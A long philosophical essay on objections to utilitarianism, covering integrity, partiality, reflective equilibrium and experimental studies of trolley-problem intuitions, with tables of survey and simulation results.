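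A stronger reply is that the objection depends on what George is committed to. If he wants fewer chemical weapons in the world, he serves his cause by taking the job and working slowly. Refusing serves it only if he is committed to having no part in making them. Williams can say that this is George's commitment, and that people who hate cruelty don't merely want there to be less of it. But then the objection implies that George may refuse even though the weapons will kill more people as a result, and its appeal depends on how many.

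Railton adds that people often acquire their deepest projects in youth, from their family or class, and ought to examine those projects. Many men built their lives around arrangements that women's demands for equality disrupted. The men's loss was real, but it was a poor reason to keep the arrangements.

Venkatesh, a utilitarian, thinks the best version of the integrity objection is psychological. On this version, someone who really accepted utilitarianism could not be committed to anything, because she would regard her projects impartially and be ready to give them up. He replies that every project depends on the work of many other people, and that seeing this makes impartiality less alien than Williams supposed. This reply may persuade someone committed to a career, but it is harder to apply to a commitment to another person, who might reasonably mind being seen as dispensable.

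### Whether the answer is obvious

Williams also complained that utilitarianism makes its answers in the two stories *obviously* right, whereas even someone who concludes that Jim should shoot might doubt that this is obvious. Richard Chappell replies that a moral theory doesn't imply anything about how obvious things are. Utilitarianism may obviously imply that Jim should shoot, but unless utilitarianism is itself obviously true, it doesn't follow that he obviously should. A sensible utilitarian is not certain that her theory is true, so she need not be certain that Jim should shoot.

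Chappell is right about the logic, and the reply defeats any argument that moves from "it isn't obvious that Jim should shoot" to "utilitarianism is false". But Williams went on to say that the issue was also what sort of considerations go into finding the answers, not just whether they are right or obvious. For a utilitarian, if all twenty lives are alike, shooting one man is better by nineteen lives, and the fact that Jim would be a killer counts against it only through its effects. So the critic can drop the claim about obviousness and argue that utilitarianism leaves out something that matters. A utilitarian can explain some of Jim's anguish by his uncertainty about ethics and his grief for the man he shoots, but has to treat the rest as a useful reluctance to kill, which he should keep in general and overcome here.

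### Loving someone for the general good

Railton illustrates the complaint about personal ties with John, a model husband. When a friend remarks on his devotion, John explains that people should help those they are specially placed to help, that he knows his wife Anne's needs better than anyone, and that he gets great satisfaction from meeting them. His reasons are sensible, but Anne might be hurt to overhear them, because she hoped that he did it for her. Williams used a similar example elsewhere, saying that a man who can save only one of two people has "one thought too many" if he saves his wife after reflecting that morality permits it.

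Non-utilitarians face this problem too. In another of Railton's stories, Helen supports her friend Lisa through a long depression, then explains that she did so because Lisa deserved it and friends have duties to each other. Lisa may find this explanation just as chilling.

Railton's answer relies on the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. He compares the consequentialist to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach tells him to think less about the score and more about the play. He learns to love the game for its own sake, and wins more often. He doesn't have to hide his wish to win from himself, and he would have dropped the new approach if it hadn't worked. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" likewise wants to live the life that does the most good, and for that reason does not try to make every decision by calculation.

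Peter Railton's example is Juan, who says he looks after his wife Linda because he loves her. Only when his friend asks about needier people does Juan add that the world is better when people can have marriages like theirs, and that those who try to save everyone tend to burn out. He doesn't act for the general good, but he would try to live differently if he thought his life was morally indefensible.

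Juan and Linda live apart and usually meet every other week. One week she is feeling low, and he pays for an extra trip, although the fare would have helped Oxfam dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Suppose the trip does 5 units of good, the well would do 30, and Juan will do 1,000 over the rest of his life. If he were detached enough to send the money, he would become more cynical and do only 900 over the rest of his life, for a total of 930 instead of 1,005. Railton says that the trip is wrong, because Juan could have stayed at home if he had tried, but that Juan ought to have the character that leads him to make it.

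Cocking and Oakley object in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* (1995) that the terms on which Juan stays married matter too, not only his motive when he buys the ticket. One of those terms is that the marriage is good for the world. Railton replies that nearly all commitments are conditional. Many wives would leave a husband who turned out to be a murderer, and we don't conclude that they never loved him. The comparison is imperfect, because a wife who leaves a murderer is responding to something about *him*, whereas Juan might have to leave Linda because strangers had become needier. Railton can say that a person with the best character would respond only to the most extreme changes. But the firmer Juan's character is, the less he acts like someone guided by the theory.

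*The alienation objection* (Chappell, 2023) offers another defence, based on the view that a utilitarian can value each person separately. John could then care about Anne directly. But she probably also wants him to care about her more than about the woman next door, and this view wouldn't explain why he should.

### How much more our own people may count

Railton thinks friendship is valuable in itself, not just for the pleasure it brings. Utilitarians who hold an objective-list theory of well-being can agree. But this alone does not justify favouring one's own friends. If friendship is good wherever it occurs, Juan should neglect his marriage whenever that would save two others like it. To favour Linda for her own sake, he needs an agent-relative reason, one that applies to him, but not to everybody, because she is his wife.

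Samuel Scheffler proposed a modest version, in which each person may give her own concerns extra weight but is always permitted to do what is best overall. The earlier example shows how much extra weight an ordinary life requires. A woman earning $80,000 may stop giving to people on $800 a year once a dollar does them no more good than it does her household, after her household's good is given the extra weight.

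| Weight on her own household | Income at which she may stop giving | Share she must give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | $800 | 99% |
| 10 | $8,000 | 90% |
| 50 | $40,000 | 50% |
| 90 | $72,000 | 10% |
| 100 | $80,000 | 0% |

The table's figures are exaggerated, since they ignore the income a donor would lose by impoverishing herself and the cost of getting money to the poor. Still, a father can justify saving his own drowning child instead of two strangers by giving his child a little more than twice a stranger's weight, while justifying giving nothing to the poor takes a weight of about a hundred. So most people's spending is hard to justify by the partiality they would defend in a rescue, and a person can reject utilitarianism for her family's sake and still owe strangers a great deal.

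Giving extra weight to one's own good also permits too much if nothing else limits it. Shelly Kagan pointed out that someone who may count her own good a hundred times over would be allowed to harm a stranger whenever she gained more than a hundredth of what he lost. Scheffler's proposal therefore seems to need constraints, which have difficulties of their own.

It also leaves out most parents' belief that the father at the water's edge not only *may* save his own child but *must*, and that his child could fairly complain if he swam to the other two. A utilitarian can say that parents who love their children this fiercely usually do the most good, that nobody should blame the father for acting on that love, and that saving his own child was still wrong. Someone who thinks that special ties matter in themselves says he did the right thing, but she then has to explain which ties matter in this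 way, since people have felt the same loyalty to their race. She can answer that parents and children share a life and depend on each other, as members of a race do not, but a utilitarian will reply that those are the ties that do the most good.

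## Balancing principles against judgements about cases

In the case of the father at the water's edge, a utilitarian keeps the principle that everyone counts equally and gives up the judgement that he must save his own child, while her critic keeps the judgement and gives up the principle. Most objections to utilitarianism end in a choice of this kind. Moral philosophers usually make it by the method of reflective equilibrium, whether or not they name it.

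### The method step by step

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s while asking what makes a rule of logic a good one. His answer was that a good rule leads to inferences we accept, and a good inference follows rules we accept. When the two conflict, we change whichever we are more willing to give up. Goodman admitted that this is a circle but thought it a harmless one. John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice*. In his version a person proceeds roughly as follows:

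1. She collects her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she knows the facts, is calm and has nothing to gain from the answer.
2. She looks for principles that would lead to those judgements and explain them.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever is less secure.
4. She tries the result on new cases and repeats the process until nothing needs changing.

Considered judgements can be general claims, such as "one person's pain matters as much as another's", as well as judgements about cases. Rawls called even the firmest ones only provisional fixed points, but he discarded any that people hold with little confidence. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, points out the danger that a man with far-right views who feels only a faint pull towards equality would have to drop that judgement before he could find a principle to support it.

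A narrow equilibrium matches principles to a person's initial judgements and changes those judgements only slightly. Rawls wanted a wide equilibrium, and Norman Daniels, another American philosopher, worked out what it involves. In a wide equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about subjects such as psychology and the purpose of morality. Daniels also required a background theory to have some support besides the judgements that the principle already fits, because otherwise it would only repeat them.

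### Diverting a trolley and taking organs

Suppose someone starts with the principle "do not harm one person to save more". She also judges that a passer-by may divert the runaway trolley from five workmen to one, and that the surgeon may not take the young man's organs. The principle fits her judgement about the surgeon but forbids diverting the trolley. She is surer about the trolley than about the principle, so she changes it to "do not *use* one person to save more". The passer-by does not need the man on the side track to save the five, so the new principle fits both judgements.

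Then she considers Judith Jarvis Thomson's looping track. If she agrees with Thomson that the extra track makes no great difference, the passer-by may still throw the switch, although he now needs the man's body to stop the trolley. So she tries a new principle, "you may turn an existing danger from more people towards fewer, but not create a new one". This fits all three cases and also forbids pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, so she has reached a narrow equilibrium.

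To widen it, she has to ask why turning a danger should differ morally from creating one when someone dies either way. She might answer that people have a special authority over their own bodies. Under Daniels's condition, this answer helps only if she has other reasons to believe in that authority, such as her judgements about forced labour. The answer also fits the principle about using people better than the principle about dangers, so she would have to reconsider the looping track case.

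A utilitarian can begin with the same two verdicts and reach a different conclusion. Her principle, to save the most lives when nothing else is at stake, agrees with the verdict on the trolley but conflicts with the verdict on the surgeon. She explains the surgeon verdict by the usefulness of a firm rule against killing patients, and gives up that verdict. Both people have followed the procedure. They disagree about which belief was less secure at the third step, and the method provides no way to measure that.

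Thomson later revised her verdict on the passer-by. In "Turning the Trolley" (2008) she gave him a third option, sending the trolley towards himself. If he would not sacrifice himself, she argued, he cannot decently sacrifice the workman, so he must leave the switch alone. Without the earlier verdict, the simple principle she might have started with fits her judgements again. In *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, Rechnitzer (2022) reconstructed Thomson's reasoning step by step and found that one of the changes to her commitments was defensible, but that she had not reached a justified equilibrium.

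### Counting the counterexamples

Michael Huemer thinks that utilitarianism conflicts with so many strong and widely shared intuitions that it is hard to see how anyone could justify it. Richard Chappell replies in *Utilitarianism and Reflective Equilibrium* that these conflicts are shallow, because they concern which acts we call wrong. He thinks that intuitions about what *matters* are deeper and should count for more when we choose a theory, and that rival theories fit those intuitions badly. For example, he argues that they protect whoever is already well off, so that in the transplant case the five patients must die merely because their organs failed and the young man's did not.

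However, calling one set of intuitions deep is itself a judgement that a critic can reject. The belief that a surgeon may not kill his patient isn't obviously more superficial than the belief that luck is morally arbitrary. T. M. Scanlon, whom Knight quotes, describes reflective equilibrium as a level playing field for judgements of every kind. Chappell may be right that some judgements deserve more weight, but that conclusion has to result from comparing them.

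Huemer's appeal to numbers needs just as much care, as his own example shows. In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer 2008), a detective separately questions six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same licence plate and the other four report four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be confident in the plate that two of them reported, because the chance that two of the six would name the same wrong plate at random is about one in 145 million. If those two had talked to each other first, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

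The same question arises about verdicts on cases. Suppose that critics have ten counterexamples, and that in each of them we would be three times as likely to reject the utilitarian answer if utilitarianism were false as if it were true. If the ten verdicts are independent, these ratios multiply:

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

If ten independent verdicts are each three times as likely if utilitarianism is false as if it is true, together they favour its falsity by 59,049 to 1. But if one shared reaction, such as horror at killing, produces all ten, the other nine add no evidence after the first, and the ratio stays at 3 to 1. These figures are invented, and the real ratio also depends on how well utilitarians can explain each reaction. If we would feel nearly the same horror even if the killing were right, each verdict might be only 1.2 times as likely if the theory is false.

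| Each verdict is likelier if the theory is false by | One source | Five sources | Ten sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 | 243 | 59,049 |
| 1.2 times | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 |

Someone who already gave utilitarianism odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, because of the theoretical arguments, divides the number in the table by 9. In the top row, she should think it false by 6,561 to 1 if there are ten independent sources, but still think it true by 3 to 1 if there is only one. In the bottom row, she should remain a utilitarian however many sources there are.

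The right number seems to be somewhere between one and ten. Chappell's explanation, that we are reacting to the killer's recklessness, covers the cases of the surgeon, the judge and perhaps the grandmother, but not Huemer's case of the serial killer's cookie, where nobody is taking any risk. Killing, promising, desert, aggregation and family ties look like at least five different subjects. A utilitarian who wants to stay in the bottom row therefore needs a good explanation for each, and her explanations for killing and promising are better than her explanation for desert.

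In *A Bayesian Analysis Of When Utilitarianism Diverges From Our Intuitions*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that conflicts between utilitarianism and our intuitions are no evidence against utilitarianism, since fallible intuitions would conflict with the true theory too. He imagines a device that solves mathematical problems correctly 90 per cent of the time. One equation agrees with the device on 88 problems out of 100, and a rival equation agrees with it on all 100. He prefers the first, because a correct equation should disagree with the device about ten times.

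Assuming the device's mistakes are independent, its answers would be $9^{12}$, or about 282 billion, times as probable if the rival equation were correct, which counts against him. If a single fault caused all 12 disagreements, the figure falls to about nine. His better point is that people can choose some of the rival's constants to suit themselves. An equation adjusted until it matched the device would match it whether or not it was correct. He thinks deontologists have adjusted their principles to match our intuitions in the same way, and the repeated changes to the trolley principle above give him some support.

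Bentham's Bulldog says that many independent axioms lead to utilitarianism. But Harsanyi's veil of ignorance, his theorem and the argument from dominance all treat two lotteries as equally good when everyone has the same chances in both, so Myerson's egalitarian can reject all three arguments for the same reason.

### Prejudice and coherence

In 1974 Peter Singer objected to Rawls's method of treating our moral judgements rather like observations that a scientific theory has to fit. He argued that many of these judgements might come from discarded religions, warped attitudes to sex, or customs that helped groups survive in conditions long gone. He concluded that, if so, we should set them aside and start from principles as close to self-evident as we can find, as he thought Sidgwick had done. Richard Brandt, an American utilitarian, similarly thought the method was little more than "a re-shuffling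 of one's initial prejudices", according to *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025).

The charge is fair against a narrow equilibrium. In a wide one, a person who learns that her disgust at something comes from an outdated taboo can use that as a reason to stop trusting it. Singer replied in 2005 that a method which can accommodate every criticism is close to vacuous. Scanlon accepts much of this, but points out that the method still forbids deciding before the comparison that a whole class of judgements is justified or worthless. Singer wants to dismiss verdicts on cases in this way. A self-evident axiom is also a judgement that somebody makes. Even so, the method contributes less than its popularity suggests, because it requires people to consider everything but doesn't specify how much each consideration should count.

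Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a harder problem in 2010. They describe a man who believes that we are morally required to kill people at random. His belief can pass Rawls's tests, because he may be well informed, calm and disinterested. He can then adjust his principles until they cohere perfectly with it. Knight compares him to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and still gets bad results, for which we don't blame science. But unlike the creationist, who ignores evidence, this man need not ignore any of his own judgements.

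Scanlon has a better answer. He says that following the method carefully does not guarantee that a person is justified. When someone reaches a different equilibrium, we should find where their reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better choice there. This lets us say that the random killer is simply wrong, but it also means accepting Kelly and McGrath's main point, that coherence is not worth much unless the starting judgements are reasonable.

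Defenders of reflective equilibrium have tended to alter the method to suit each objection. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, therefore ask whether any single version can answer all the objections. They conclude that one can, but only if it does not depend on the theory that beliefs are justified because they cohere, which many people take to be the method's foundation.

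### Trusting abstract principles more

Huemer's earlier work unexpectedly supports Bentham's Bulldog's preference for general principles. In 2008, Huemer argued that judgements about particular cases are more vulnerable to bias because they arouse stronger emotions, and because culture and natural selection are more likely to shape our feelings about babies, incest or strangers than our views about abstract questions of value. He thought that favouring general principles was probably the best hope for anyone defending a revisionary theory such as utilitarianism.

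Abstract principles also have a weakness, because people judge them by the examples that come to mind. It sounds right, for instance, that if one event causes another, the second would not have happened without the first. But if two assassins fire at the same man, the first bullet may kill him even though the second would have killed him a moment later. Most people who hear of this case readily give up the principle.

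Huemer considered one kind of abstract judgement unusually trustworthy: formal judgements, which restrict what a moral theory can look like without calling anything good or bad. One example is transitivity, the principle that anything better than B must also be better than whatever B is better than. Another is that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both, which is the principle that caused the trouble with Mary's two dials. When someone offers a counterexample to such a principle, people tend to call it a paradox instead of giving up the principle.

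"The right act is always the one with the best outcome" isn't formal in this sense, so it may be open to the same mistake as the principle about causes. People may find it plausible because they are thinking of a choice between saving five lives and saving one. If so, the surgeon is an example they overlooked, like the second assassin. We can test this by asking whether the principle still seems plausible with the counterexample in mind. It does to Chappell but not to most people, so the test doesn't settle their disagreement.

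### Simulating the method

Most descriptions of reflective equilibrium leave the weighing vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote a computer program that carries it out. In their main example, the whole subject consists of seven sentences and their negations, with fixed logical links between them. A simulated person starts by accepting some of the sentences, and her theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles. The program scores each combination of theory and judgements by a formula:

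$$Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F$$

$A$ measures how closely the theory's consequences match her current judgements. $S$ measures how systematic the theory is, and is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences. $F$ measures how many of her original judgements she has kept. The program finds the best theory for her judgements, then the best judgements for that theory, and repeats these two steps until neither changes.

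One person in the example begins with five consistent judgements. Two principles are available to her, but they cannot both be true. Each implies three of the judgements and contradicts one of the other two. She could end in either of two equally good positions, and chance decides which. If she reverses one of the five judgements at the start, only one best position remains. So a person's principles can depend on a single judgement, even if she felt no surer of it than of the others.

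The program also ran on 500 random sets of starting judgements. It reached the highest available score in 95 per cent of them, and in 75 per cent of those the theory implied all the person's final judgements and nothing else. When the weights varied at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. The procedure is therefore fairly good at finding the best position, provided somebody has first decided what counts as best.

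The disagreement between Huemer and Chappell is roughly about the weights in the formula. Raising $F$ preserves more of a person's original verdicts, while raising $S$ more often favours a single powerful principle. Beisbart and colleagues say that whether the method is too conservative depends on these weights, and their own choice strongly favours system over loyalty to the starting point. The model gives all judgements equal strength, so it cannot represent Huemer's complaint that some of the intuitions against utilitarianism are especially strong. It mainly represents narrow equilibrium, though a programmer could build background theories into the logical links.

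Later simulations have tested whether people who use reflective equilibrium come to agree. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) found that simulated people with different starting views seldom reached the same position, but their positions became closer and contradicted each other less often. Far fewer positions could be equilibria than could be starting points, so the method did not justify every position. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) used a different model and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) tested four variants of the original program and found that the results depended heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. It drew no general conclusion about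 how well the model performs.

In a more recent simulation by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, which Brun and colleagues summarise, group members treated one another's verdicts as precedents, and groups that communicated more were more likely to agree on a principle. This is encouraging if the aim is agreement, but the more people's verdicts influence one another, the weaker their agreement is as evidence for the principle.

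The philosopher Folke Tersman proposes instead that people should not start from judgements that equally thoughtful people dispute. In the debate about utilitarianism, this would probably exclude both the verdict on the surgeon and the utilitarian principle as starting points, and it would leave fewer judgements for choosing between the remaining theories. Tersman accepts that with fewer starting judgements, it is more likely that several equilibria will fit.

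### The historical record

Another way to compare moral theories is to look at what their supporters believed before most people did. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that utilitarians have tended to be right early, and that this is a reason to trust them where their views still sound strange. He cites Mill on women's suffrage, Sidgwick on women's education, and Singer on factory farming. He also cites Jeremy Bentham, who argued around 1785, in an essay he never published, that sex between men should not be a crime because it harmed nobody. England still hanged men for it at the time.

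This impressive list omits the failures. Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in *On Liberty* he called despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. Edwin Chadwick, once Bentham's secretary, helped design England's Poor Law of 1834, which deliberately made conditions in workhouses harsher than those of the poorest labourer outside. At the Andover workhouse in the 1840s, inmates who crushed bones for fertiliser were so hungry that they gnawed them. Chadwick later campaigned for drains and clean water, which saved many lives, so even his record is hard to judge.

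Supporters of other theories also had early successes. Quakers in Pennsylvania protested against slavery in 1688, sixty years before Bentham was born. The French philosopher Condorcet argued for women's votes from natural rights in 1790, long before Mill raised the issue in Parliament. Kant condemned the European conquest of other continents in 1795, though he also thought sex between men was a crime against nature. Utilitarians disagreed with each other about empire. Bentham urged France to free its colonies in 1793, and he and Mill disagreed mainly about how colonial rule affected people, not about whether their happiness counted.

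A fair test would list the moral questions of a period in advance and score every school on all of them, but nobody seems to have done this. The scoring would also rely on our present judgements. Bentham's Bulldog says that human moral intuitions have been terrible, so he needs some reason to trust the ones that now lead us to call Bentham right. He can reply that those judgements have survived two centuries of argument. That is a good reply, but many common beliefs about patients' rights have also survived much argument.

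Most of the utilitarians' successes also came from counting people, or animals, whom others had ignored. Kantians and Christians can agree that these people and animals count without accepting that a large enough gain to some people justifies seriously harming others. The utilitarians' record is worse where they defended imposing burdens for a greater good, as with despotism and the workhouse. Chadwick's drains are a partial exception, because landlords had to pay for them against their will, but the landlords lost only money.

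## What experiments show about moral intuitions

Critics of utilitarianism treat people's judgments about invented cases as evidence against it, and utilitarians often reply that a bias or a useful habit explains those judgments. Psychologists have tested such explanations since about 2000, mostly with two versions of the runaway trolley problem. In the switch case, a bystander can turn the trolley away from five people and towards one. In the footbridge case, he can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into its path. In both cases, acting means that one person dies instead of five, yet most people would turn the trolley and would not push the man.

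### Emotion, calculation and physical force

Joshua Greene, an American philosopher and psychologist, suspected that people feel alarm at the footbridge case that they don't feel at the switch case. In 2001 he and his colleagues scanned the brains of two groups of nine people while they judged about 60 dilemmas. When people considered harming someone up close, brain areas that earlier research had linked to emotion were more active, and areas linked to working memory were less active. People who approved of such harms also took longer to answer than people who rejected them. Greene concluded that we have a fast, emotional way of judging, which usually leads us to reject harming anyone, and a slower one, in which we weigh costs and benefits. Psychologists call this the dual-process account.

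Some later results support the idea that emotion drives refusals to sacrifice one person for others, while approvals take calculation. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six patients with damage to a brain area that links emotion to decisions were unusually willing to approve harms like pushing someone to their death to save others. In 2008 Greene's group gave people a distracting task while they judged dilemmas. The distraction slowed approvals of a sacrifice by about three quarters of a second and did not slow refusals. If approval takes calculation, one might also expect distracted people to approve less often, but they did not.

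Other results fit this account badly. When Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 response times, the pattern depended on a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone immediately rejects the proposed act, such as killing an unpleasant boss. In a 2012 brain-scanning study, Guy Kahane and colleagues used a wider range of cases, including some in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one, such as telling a white lie to prevent harm. Differences in brain activity depended mostly on whether an answer was intuitive and much less on whether it was utilitarian. In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for a first answer under time pressure and a second after reflection. Most people who approved the sacrifice in their second answer had already approved it in their first. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a December 2025 critique of the whole account, argues that psychologists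 have accepted a simple opposition between utilitarianism and deontology and built their tests around it.

Greene's findings about the push itself have held up better. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2009, different people judged different versions of the footbridge case.

| How the man comes to fall | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| The agent pushes him by hand | 31% |
| The agent pushes him with a pole | 33% |
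| The agent, standing near him, opens a trapdoor with a switch | 59% |
| The agent opens the trapdoor from a distance | 63% |

Approval depended on whether the agent's own muscles supplied the force that moved the man, which Greene calls personal force. Touching him or standing near him made almost no difference. Personal force mattered much less when the death was only a side effect. In one such version, the agent has to run along a narrow bridge to reach a switch and knocks someone off on the way, and 81 per cent of people approved. So people objected most when the agent used personal force and the killing was a means to the rescue.

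### The same cases in 45 countries

Greene's participants were Americans. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated his experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Each person judged one trolley case and one case with the same structure, involving a speedboat and drowning swimmers, and rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

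Personal force lowered the ratings of the trolley sacrifice in all three groups of countries, by 0.59 points in the Western group, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern. The evidence for a combined effect of force and intention was less consistent across the groups. The researchers calculated how many times more likely their results would be if the combined effect existed than if it did not, and counted a ratio above 10 as strong evidence. The ratio was about 150 billion in the Western group, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern, where the results were slight evidence against the effect. The researchers had also expected people in collectivist societies to react more strongly, but found no strong evidence of this.

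The main analysis left out 80.6 per cent of the participants, most often because they already knew such dilemmas. A second planned analysis kept the people who knew them. In that analysis, personal force still mattered in every group, and the evidence for the combined effect became strong in the Southern group.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to the switch case, the footbridge case and Thomson's looping track. In every country, people approved most of turning the trolley, less of using the man on the loop and least of pushing, but approval rates varied considerably between countries. Fewer people approved of these sacrifices in societies where it is hard to leave friends and associates for new ones. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, reports that people in all 45 countries Bago studied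 also preferred the sacrifice in the switch case to the one on the footbridge.

A shared ordering does not show why people share it. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, published in 2025, objects that Awad's team had no evidence that the ordering comes from basic mental processes rather than cultural norms. Every society needs norms against violence, so norms might produce the same ordering everywhere. A deontologist can offer a third explanation, that people everywhere have noticed a real moral difference.

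### Whether philosophers judge more steadily

Philosophers who rely on intuitions often say that the public's mistakes don't matter, because trained people would not make them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case. Half also judged the push, and the rest judged a version in which the agent pulls a lever to drop a man through a trapdoor. The researchers varied which case came first. They also made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider other ways of describing the case.

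| Cases judged | Rated them equally bad when the switch came first | Rated them equally bad when the switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and switch | 24% | 45% |
| Trapdoor and switch | 46% | 70% |

These figures cover both groups, and philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Waiting did not reduce the shift, and neither did having held a stable opinion beforehand. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases equally in one order and 56 per cent did so in the other. This shift was larger than other philosophers', but the group was small and the difference between the groups could be chance.

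Wording had a large effect too. The researchers described a disease that would kill 800 people and a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Both options save an expected 200 lives. In the first such case they saw, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the description counted the people who would be saved, and 79 per cent chose it when the description counted the people who would die.

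Later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a 2021 guest post on Daily Nous. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) also reported that the order of the cases changed which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards, but that result has not held up. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent accepted the principle that using a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect if they had seen the cases in one order, and 46 per cent if they had seen them in the other. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

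The order in which people saw the cases affected their verdict on the switch more than their verdict on the push. On a scale where 1 is extremely good, 4 is neutral and 7 is extremely bad, people on average rated throwing the switch 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they had just judged another case. The average rating for the push changed only from 5.5 to 5.2. Utilitarians sometimes cite order effects as a reason to distrust verdicts on cases, but the verdict that changed more here is the one they agree with. So anyone who adjusts her principles to her judgements, as reflective equilibrium requires, has more reason to start from the verdict on the push than from the verdict on the switch.

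PhilPapers' *Survey Results* report the answers that 1,785 philosophers gave in 2020, 23 per cent of those invited. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one view.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Switch case | Switch 63%, don't switch 13% |
| Footbridge case | Push 22%, don't push 56% |

Many of the remaining philosophers in the PhilPapers survey declined to choose. On the footbridge question, 9 per cent were undecided, 5 per cent thought there was no fact of the matter, and 4 per cent found the question too unclear. Among those who picked one of the two answers, 28 per cent would push the man and 83 per cent would pull the switch. Greene's figures for the public are 31 per cent for pushing and, in his book *Moral Tribes*, 87 per cent for switching. The questions differed slightly, but decades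 of philosophical argument do not seem to have moved philosophers' answers far from the public's.

The organisers also found an order effect. Among philosophers who would not push, 67 per cent of those who answered the footbridge question first would throw the switch, compared with 84 per cent of the others. Among people who had also taken the 2009 survey, no answer gained more support than "don't switch", and Thomson's opinion changed in the same direction.

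### What psychologists mean by "utilitarian"

Psychologists usually call approving the sacrifice the "utilitarian" response, whatever the person's reason. Someone may approve of the push because he cares equally about all six people, or because killing doesn't bother him. Bago and colleagues warn their readers about this, but newspaper readers seldom saw such warnings.

In 2011 Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro gave 208 students sacrificial dilemmas and personality questionnaires. Students who approved of more sacrifices scored higher on psychopathic traits, on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and on the feeling that life has no meaning. *The Economist* covered the study under the line "Utilitarians are not nice people", though the study had not looked at people who believed in utilitarianism. Bartels and Pizarro were instead criticising psychologists who treated the utilitarian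 answer as the correct one, since by that standard people with nasty characters would make the fewest moral mistakes.

In 2015, Kahane and his colleagues tested whether people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several also show the impartial concern for others that utilitarianism requires. In one of their four studies, these people were more sympathetic to egoism, gave less money to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. In two others, approving of such sacrifices was unrelated to thinking that we should help distant strangers or make sacrifices ourselves, even when the researchers spelled out the utilitarian reasons for doing so.

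In 2018 the group published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements that people rate for agreement. Five measure *impartial beneficence*, for example that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. Four measure *instrumental harm*, for example that one may torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. In the general population the two scores were largely independent. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to be more empathic and more religious, while those who scored high on instrumental harm tended to be less empathic and more psychopathic. Among moral philosophers, however, the two scores were closely correlated.

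Someone can therefore score high on one half of the scale without being a utilitarian. For example, a devout woman who would give a kidney to a stranger may think it is a sin to kill one person to save five. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (2025) reports that Kahane's team also checked the scale against six dilemmas, three about harming someone for the greater good and three about self-sacrifice and impartiality.

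Paul Conway, Greene and others replied in 2018 that they had always used "utilitarian" for any judgement that favours the greater good, whatever the motive. They also showed that philosophers who call themselves utilitarians or consequentialists are especially likely to approve of sacrifices. Their main criticism was that studies recording only whether people accept or reject a sacrifice cannot distinguish someone who cares a great deal about saving lives from someone who doesn't mind causing harm.

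To separate the two, Conway's group used pairs of dilemmas. In one of each pair the harm does more good than bad, and in the other it doesn't, as when someone proposes torture to stop a bomb full of paint. Let $R_1$ be the share of worthwhile harms that a person rejects and $R_2$ the share of pointless ones. Her concern for outcomes, $U$, and her aversion to harming, $D$, are then

$$U = R_2 - R_1 \qquad D = \frac{R_1}{1-U}$$

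In theory, someone who judges by outcomes rejects only the pointless harms, while someone averse to harming rejects both kinds. The two people below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Rejects worthwhile harms | Rejects pointless harms | $U$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 10% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

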